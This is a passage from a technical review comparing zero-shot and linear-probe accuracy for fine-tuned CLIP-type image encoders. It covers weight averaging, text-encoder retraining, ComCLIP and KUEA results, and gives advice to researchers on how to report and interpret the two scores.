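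Xia tested weight mixing on classes outside the target dataset. After full fine-tuning on EuroSAT, the models kept 43.9% of their zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100. Mixing their weights equally with the pretrained ones raised this share to 90.8%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy on EuroSAT was still 94.5%. Absolute accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from about 27% to 56%, compared with 61% for unmodified CLIP.

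For a user, this is probably the most practical repair, because it takes no images or extra training and the repaired model runs as fast as the original. It also shows that the model did not have to forget so much to learn EuroSAT, since a model not far from the fine-tuned one does well on both EuroSAT and the other tasks.

Restoring zero-shot accuracy by averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones provides very little evidence that the fine-tuned encoder could still distinguish the classes. Suppose the encoder is a single matrix that originally maps cats to (0.8, 0.6) and dogs to (0.6, 0.8), and fine-tuning moves both to (0.7, 0.7). Averaging the two matrices puts cats at (0.75, 0.65) and dogs at (0.65, 0.75), and zero-shot accuracy rises from 50% back to 100%. The restored distinction comes entirely from the original weights, because the fine-tuned encoder maps both animals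 to the same point.

The objection also applies to real encoders, which are not linear. At α = 0 the formula returns the pretrained model, so retention is full regardless of what fine-tuning did. Xia concludes only that moving the weights back restores retention, and does not claim that the change in the features caused the forgetting.

### Fitting the text to the images

One can also freeze the image encoder and retrain the text encoder to match it. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2021) showed in *LiT* that this can work well. Their method, locked-image tuning, starts with an image encoder that has already learned good features and trains a text encoder on images and their captions with the usual contrastive loss. They describe this as teaching the text model to "read out" the image features.

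With a large image encoder, the method reached 85.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet after training on 18 billion image-text pairs, counting repeats. With 300 million pairs, it still reached 81.7%, while CLIP reached 76.2% with 12.8 billion.

Freezing the image encoder turned out to be better than letting it adapt. In a smaller comparison on the same kind of data, ImageNet accuracy was as follows:

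| Image encoder | Text encoder | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained and frozen | Trained from scratch | 70.1% |
| Pretrained, then trained further | Trained from scratch | 57.2% |
| Trained from scratch | Trained from scratch | 50.6% |

The method also worked with encoders trained on images without labels or captions. An encoder can therefore learn good visual features first and be aligned with text later. This supports keeping an encoder with intact features even after its zero-shot accuracy has collapsed.

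Training a new text encoder doesn't show that the original match between images and text survived in a hidden form. Captions name what is in the picture, so hundreds of millions of them will include many stadiums, harbours and golf courses, and a text encoder trained on them learns those classes from examples. Critics who object to a probe's use of labels could object to this method for the same reason. Its advantage over a probe is that the new text encoder accepts any phrase. Zhai and colleagues also started from undamaged image encoders, and how well the method would work on one damaged by narrow fine-tuning is an open question.

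A text-side repair that needs much less computation would learn a rule relating text embeddings to image classes from the target dataset, then apply it to other classes. *CAST* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that one linear map from CLIP's text embeddings to the weights of an image classifier, fitted on some classes, should also work for new ones. For an encoder fine-tuned on EuroSAT, though, the ten classes provide only ten examples, which determine the map along at most ten of the text space's 512 dimensions. The text embeddings for "stadium" and "harbour" would mostly lie outside those dimensions. The approach would be more likely to work with a target dataset of a thousand classes.

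### Abilities that came back after other training

In models that answer in words, lost abilities sometimes return when nobody is trying to restore them. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, trained one such model, LLaVA-OneVision, on five tasks in turn. After each task they tested it on eight held-out benchmarks, which included questions about charts, documents and science diagrams. The average scores depended on which part of the model they trained:

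| Last task trained | Language model | Image encoder | Attention layers of the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Naming birds | 76.3 | 75.6 | 76.7 |
| Counting objects | 66.4 | 72.7 | 76.3 |
| Medical questions | 74.3 | 70.3 | 76.3 |
| Reading text in images | 74.1 | 75.0 | 76.9 |
| Telling the time | 66.9 | 71.0 | 76.5 |

Training the whole language model on counting lowered its score by 9.9 points, and training it on medical questions then restored 7.9 of them. The score on chart questions alone rose by 11.5 points during the medical stage. The model is unlikely to have learned about charts from pathology images, so most of that ability must have survived the counting stage.

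Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss to the model's habit of answering with numbers. They measured how much probability the model gave to number words while captioning ordinary pictures, and found that it correlated with the held-out losses (rank correlation 0.84). After the counting task, one version of the model described a picture of knitted boots as "There are 2 boots that are grey and orange." After the medical questions, which call for other kinds of answers, it went back to ordinary descriptions. The held-out score did not fully return to 76.4, and they suspect the medical task introduced a milder bias of its own.

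This looks more like the bias that Mai and colleagues removed by adding a constant to some class scores than like features drifting away from their texts. The image encoder did not change in these runs.

The runs that trained only the image encoder are closer to the CLIP case, but their recovery is less convincing. The average rose from 70.3 to 75.0 after the model was trained to read text in images. More than three-fifths of that gain came from three benchmarks of documents, infographics and charts, which mainly test reading text, so the encoder may simply have relearned that skill.

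*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied language models trained on an artificial grammar. It found that fine-tuning quickly stopped the models from using certain rules, but their internal representations of those rules lasted far longer before slowly drifting.

### The missing test on CLIP

The most direct test would be to fit a map on unlabelled images for a fine-tuned CLIP model, then measure zero-shot accuracy on classes used in neither the fine-tuning nor the fitting of the map. No published study appears to have done this, though it would take little compute. The natural starting point is the opening case, where fine-tuning on EuroSAT lowered zero-shot accuracy on RESISC45 by 28 points but hardly changed linear-probe accuracy.

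The experimenter would compare re-centring, an orthogonal map with a shift, and an unrestricted linear map. They should choose any settings, such as a penalty on large weights, only by how well the map predicts the pretrained embeddings of held-out unlabelled images. They would use RESISC45's labels only to score the result.

The choice of images for fitting the map matters most, and at least three sets are worth trying. Anyone who has fine-tuned on EuroSAT already has its images, but if the fine-tuned features mainly separate its ten classes, they may vary in too few directions to determine the rest of the map. A large set of everyday photographs, with aerial views removed, would cover far more directions. RESISC45's training images without their labels would give the best fit, but the map would then learn how the pretrained encoder arranges the test classes.

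The experimenter should also fit the same maps from a network trained from scratch on EuroSAT to get a lower baseline, and repeat the whole test over several fine-tuning runs.

If a map fitted on everyday photographs recovered 20 of the 28 lost points, and the same procedure with the unrelated encoder came nowhere near that accuracy, it would be hard to argue that the probe had learned the aerial scenes afresh from its labels. If only the map fitted on RESISC45 images worked, the result would add little to what the probe already shows. If every map failed while the probe stayed near 90%, two explanations would remain: the features might have moved too irregularly for a single linear map to capture, or the probe's 18,900 labels might account for more of its accuracy than its defenders suppose. Repeating the probe with only a few labels per class would help distinguish them.

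## Whether the two scores rank models differently, and which to report

Zero-shot and linear-probe accuracy often rank models the same way, and a developer can then use either one to choose between them. For example, averaging fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones restored much of the zero-shot accuracy in Xia's experiments, and it also reduced the drop in probe accuracy in Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments. After standard fine-tuning on EuroSAT, it reduced the average drop in probe accuracy over five held-out datasets from 5.62 points to 1.23. In other comparisons, the two scores favor different models.

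### Further training with a frozen text encoder

Wang and colleagues provide many such comparisons. They trained CLIP's image encoder for one more epoch on CC3M, a set of about three million web images with captions, and kept the text encoder frozen. Their method, ComCLIP, adds together three losses. The contrastive loss is the one from CLIP's pretraining. The anchor loss penalises the squared distance between an image's new embedding and its original one. The relational loss pushes the similarities between images toward those in DINOv2. Testing every combination on a ViT-B/16 gave these average accuracies:

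| Losses | Zero-shot accuracy, 12 datasets | Probe accuracy, 5 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 61.82% | 44.70% |
| Contrastive | 62.90% | 44.04% |
| Anchor | 61.82% | 44.79% |
| Relational | 56.64% | 44.42% |
| Anchor and relational | 61.36% | 45.50% |
| Contrastive and relational | 62.49% | 47.15% |
| Contrastive and anchor | 63.35% | 48.60% |
| All three | 63.15% | 48.74% |

Across the eight models, the rank correlation between zero-shot accuracy and probe accuracy is only about 0.54. Fine-tuning with the contrastive loss alone raised zero-shot accuracy by 1.08 points, and that model ranks third by zero-shot accuracy but last by probe accuracy. Combining the anchor and relational losses did the opposite, lowering zero-shot accuracy and raising probe accuracy relative to the original model.

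The anchor loss has almost no effect on its own, because the distance it penalises starts at zero. Adding it to the contrastive loss raised probe accuracy by 4.56 points. Most results come from a single run, but that gain is far larger than the variation between runs. Over three runs of the full method, the standard deviation was 0.13 points for zero-shot accuracy and 0.35 for probe accuracy.

The 0.66-point fall in probe accuracy after contrastive training is harder to distinguish from noise. However, Wang and colleagues also tried the contrastive loss with five batch sizes from 128 to 2,048. In every run, zero-shot accuracy was higher than the original model's, and probe accuracy was lower by 0.07 to 2.55 points.

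The best training settings can also depend on which score is used. With the contrastive loss alone, raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.07 cut zero-shot accuracy from 62.90% to 57.90% but barely changed probe accuracy (44.04% to 43.95%). The best temperature was 0.01 for zero-shot accuracy and 0.005 for probe accuracy. Training with the full method for a second epoch raised probe accuracy by 1.24 points but lowered zero-shot accuracy by 0.31 points.

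Wang and colleagues explain the effect of temperature through the gradient. If a wrong caption is less similar to an image than the right one by Δ, the gradient on that wrong pair is at most

(1/τ) exp(−Δ/τ)

For Δ = 0.1, this limit is about 3.4 at a temperature of 0.07 but only 0.005 at 0.01. So at a low temperature, fine-tuning barely affects pairs that CLIP already matches well.

### When the averages cover different datasets

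ImageNet is the only dataset in both of these averages, so some of the disagreement may come from the choice of datasets. Over three runs each, ComCLIP and CLIP-Refine, a method for narrowing the modality gap, had nearly the same zero-shot accuracy, at 63.00% and 62.87%. On the probe, ComCLIP scored 48.99% and CLIP-Refine 42.28%, which is below the original CLIP. These CLIP-Refine runs used captioned photographs from COCO. When both methods used CC3M, ComCLIP's lead on the probe shrank from 6.7 points to 4.1.

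More than two-thirds of ComCLIP's probe gain over the original model came from one task, counting objects in computer-generated scenes, where accuracy rose from 23.68% to 37.53%. Nearly all of CLIP-Refine's drop in probe accuracy came from estimating distances in the same kind of scene. The zero-shot tests include neither task.

Comparing scores on ImageNet alone removes this problem, but the two scores still rank models differently. Wang and colleagues list both ImageNet scores for ten versions of the ViT-B/16, and the rank correlation between them is about 0.50. CLIP-Refine trained on COCO ranks first on the probe and eighth on zero-shot accuracy. When trained on CC3M, CLIP-Refine lost 5.05 points of zero-shot accuracy but only 0.12 on the probe, much like the RESISC45 case. The probe scores of all ten models are within 1.8 points of one another, so noise may explain part of their order.

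The probe would probably have scored much higher with better training. On ImageNet, it scored 66.34% on the original CLIP, two points below the model's zero-shot accuracy, which a well-trained probe should at least match. On traffic signs, it scored 56.94%, while Mukhoti and colleagues' probe reached 86.70% on a ViT-B/32, which divides images into larger patches and is generally the weaker model. Some differences between models may therefore reflect how quickly a probe learns from their features rather than how well the features separate the classes.

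### Training on images alone

One of the methods that Wang and colleagues compare with ComCLIP is KUEA, which Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models*, designed to give CLIP some of DINOv2's sensitivity to visual detail. It trains the image encoder without captions. A kernel function k₁ turns two CLIP embeddings into a similarity score, and another, k₂, does the same for DINOv2. For a pair of images i and j, with w setting the balance between the two terms, the loss is in essence

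w · [k₁(zᵢ, zⱼ) − k₂(gᵢ, gⱼ)]² + ‖zᵢ − zᵢ⁰‖²

where z is an image's current CLIP embedding, z⁰ its original one and g its DINOv2 embedding. The last term keeps images near their old positions and so limits how much their similarity to any text can change. For ViT-B/16, average zero-shot accuracy over eleven datasets rose from 61.22% to 62.04%.

Gong and colleagues measured both scores on four further datasets with three CLIP models, and both rose in ten of the twelve comparisons. The scores clearly disagreed only on house numbers with the ViT-B/16, where zero-shot accuracy fell from 31.31% to 27.40% and probe accuracy rose from 45.02% to 49.27%. With the two larger models, both scores rose on that dataset.

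Whether KUEA or ComCLIP ranks higher can depend on the score. When Wang and colleagues tested the larger ViT-L/14, KUEA trained on ImageNet had higher probe accuracy (59.92% to 56.99%), while ComCLIP had higher zero-shot accuracy (67.75% to 66.89%). They suggest that KUEA benefited because the probe tests included ImageNet, but ImageNet contributes only about 0.1 points to KUEA's 2.9-point probe lead. Most of the lead comes from the house-number and distance-estimation tests, and the results are from single runs.

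### Differences that begin in pretraining

The two scores can also rank models differently without any fine-tuning. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* compared 30 combinations of image and text encoders trained from scratch. With a medium-sized image encoder, enlarging the text encoder from 37 million to 145 million parameters lowered average zero-shot accuracy from 38.39% to 37.59% over three runs. Probe accuracy showed no such decline. Larger text encoders spread the image embeddings more evenly, which probably helps a probe, but they also left images further from their own captions. The largest training set had about 11 million image-caption pairs, and the effect may shrink with more data.

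In Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *LeVLJEPA*, three training methods produced almost equal probe accuracy but very different zero-shot accuracy. The researchers gave all three the same image-encoder architecture and about 92 million image-text pairs. One used CLIP's contrastive loss and another used the related SigLIP loss. Their own method, LeVLJEPA, trains the model to predict a caption's embedding from its image and the reverse, without mismatched pairs. They then connected each frozen image encoder to a frozen language model through a small trained network and tested it on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs:

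| Training method | ImageNet zero-shot | ImageNet probe | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's loss | 47.32% | 65.75% | 51.6% |
| SigLIP | 50.78% | 66.34% | 49.2% |
| LeVLJEPA | 42.45% | 65.42% | 54.2% |

The three encoders' order on VQAv2 is the reverse of their order on either ImageNet score, and this held with a second language model. A likely reason is that the language model receives a separate vector for each of an image's 196 patches, whereas both ImageNet scores use one vector for the whole image. Three encoders are too few to show that good zero-shot models generally make poor components for language models, but neither ImageNet score would have identified the encoder that did best on VQAv2.

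### Two figures after training on EuroSAT

Comparing scores from different studies can exaggerate the disagreement between zero-shot and linear-probe accuracy. After full fine-tuning on EuroSAT, Xia's models kept 41.2% of their zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, while Mukhoti and colleagues found that linear-probe accuracy fell by an average of 5.72 points. Someone who saw only these two figures might conclude that fine-tuning had severely damaged the match between images and text but barely harmed the image features.

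The figures differ in more than how accuracy was measured. Xia's corresponds to a loss of about 36 points on one dataset, whereas the probe change is an average over eight. Xia trained on 1,600 images for six epochs, while the EuroSAT training set that Mukhoti and colleagues used has 19,600. In their experiment, zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by about 25 points, so the training recipe probably explains much of the difference. A fair comparison takes both scores from the same checkpoint and test images.

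### Which score answers which question

Anyone who will classify images with text prompts should report zero-shot accuracy, measured with the prompts and full list of class names that the application will use. Image search needs a separate test. CLIP-Refine and ComCLIP were level on zero-shot classification, but CLIP-Refine found the right COCO caption for an image 54.17% of the time, compared with 52.49% for ComCLIP.

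Probe accuracy is the relevant score for someone planning to train a classifier on the frozen features. The probe should be trained on features from the layer that the classifier will use, with about as many labels as the classifier will have.

If the encoder will supply images to a language model, the best test is to evaluate the complete system. ComCLIP raised the ViT-L/14's zero-shot accuracy by 1.63 points and its probe accuracy by 2.09. When Wang and colleagues put that encoder into LLaVA-1.5 without retraining anything else, four of nine benchmark scores rose, three fell and two stayed the same. The average relative change was 0.02%.

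A developer who plans to train an encoder further should first run a short trial with the intended method, because neither score measures how much more the encoder can improve. In experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues, a linear probe on the original CLIP scored 86.70% on traffic signs and 80.80% on car models. Full fine-tuning raised accuracy to 98.52% on traffic signs but only to 83.48% on car models. After the trial, the developer should measure both scores again on any tasks where the model must stay accurate.

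A claim about how much pretrained knowledge survives needs both scores.

### The layer, the baselines and the labels

To explain a gap between the scores, researchers should train the probe on the projected embedding that zero-shot classification uses, and report whether they scaled the embedding to length 1. If an application will use the features before the projection, researchers should train a separate probe on those features.

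Researchers need to compare the fine-tuned model with the pretrained encoder, using the same images, prompts and probe settings. They should also repeat the fine-tuning and list each dataset's scores, because one counting task can dominate an average. Claims about retained knowledge also need a lower baseline, which is the score of an encoder that never learned the classes.

The number of labels per class strongly affects what a probe measures. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, offer a simple way to think about this. Assume that a class's images scatter evenly around an unknown centre with variance σ², and that the class name's embedding is another noisy estimate of that centre, with variance δ². With n labelled images whose average is x̄, and a text embedding t, the best estimate of the centre is

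(n x̄ + κt) / (n + κ), where κ = σ²/δ²

The class name therefore counts as κ labelled images. With n = 0 the formula gives the zero-shot classifier, and with many images it depends almost entirely on the images. Bensaid and colleagues estimate that a name counts as much as four to eight images for CLIP-type models. With RESISC45's 420 labelled images per class, the name would contribute only 1% to 2% of the estimate, so the accuracy of a probe trained on all of them is very weak evidence of how well the images match the text. The model is a simplification, because real classes do not scatter equally in every direction.

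The number of labels can reverse a ranking. With one labelled image per class, a probe on CLIP that also used the class names averaged 71.1% over eleven datasets, compared with 62.0% for a plain probe on DINOv3, a newer model in the DINOv2 family. With 16 images per class, DINOv3 led by 86.2% to 81.4%. Reporting probe accuracy at several label counts, from one image per class to the full training set, would show these reversals.

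### Reading the two scores together

In the table below, "high" means close to the pretrained encoder's own score on the same held-out dataset, allowing for the variation between runs:

| Zero-shot | Probe | Most likely reading | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The classes remain separable and still match their names | Other held-out datasets |
| Low | High | The features separate the classes, but the text classifier no longer fits them | A probe with few labels, and a baseline encoder that never learned the classes |
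| High | Low | The match with text survived, but the probe has become less accurate | The probe's training and number of labels |
| Low | Low | Fine-tuning damaged the features as well as any match with text | Probes on earlier layers |

The RESISC45 result belongs in the second row, and CIFAR-100 after fine-tuning on house numbers belongs in the fourth.

A high zero-shot score with a low probe score is the combination most likely to come from a faulty measurement. If the probe uses the same embedding as the text classifier and still scores below it, more labels or longer training should raise the probe's score. If the probe's accuracy fell after fine-tuning but is still above the text classifier's, the drop may be real. Fine-tuning can make the classes harder to separate while moving the images closer to the right texts, and these two effects can cancel in the zero-shot score.

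Both scores also need to be compared with chance, because a model can fully retain a score that was poor to begin with. The original ViT-B/16 counted objects correctly in 21.21% of cases with text prompts and 23.68% with a probe, while guessing among the eight possible answers would give about 12.5%. An encoder that keeps both of those scores after fine-tuning still counts poorly.
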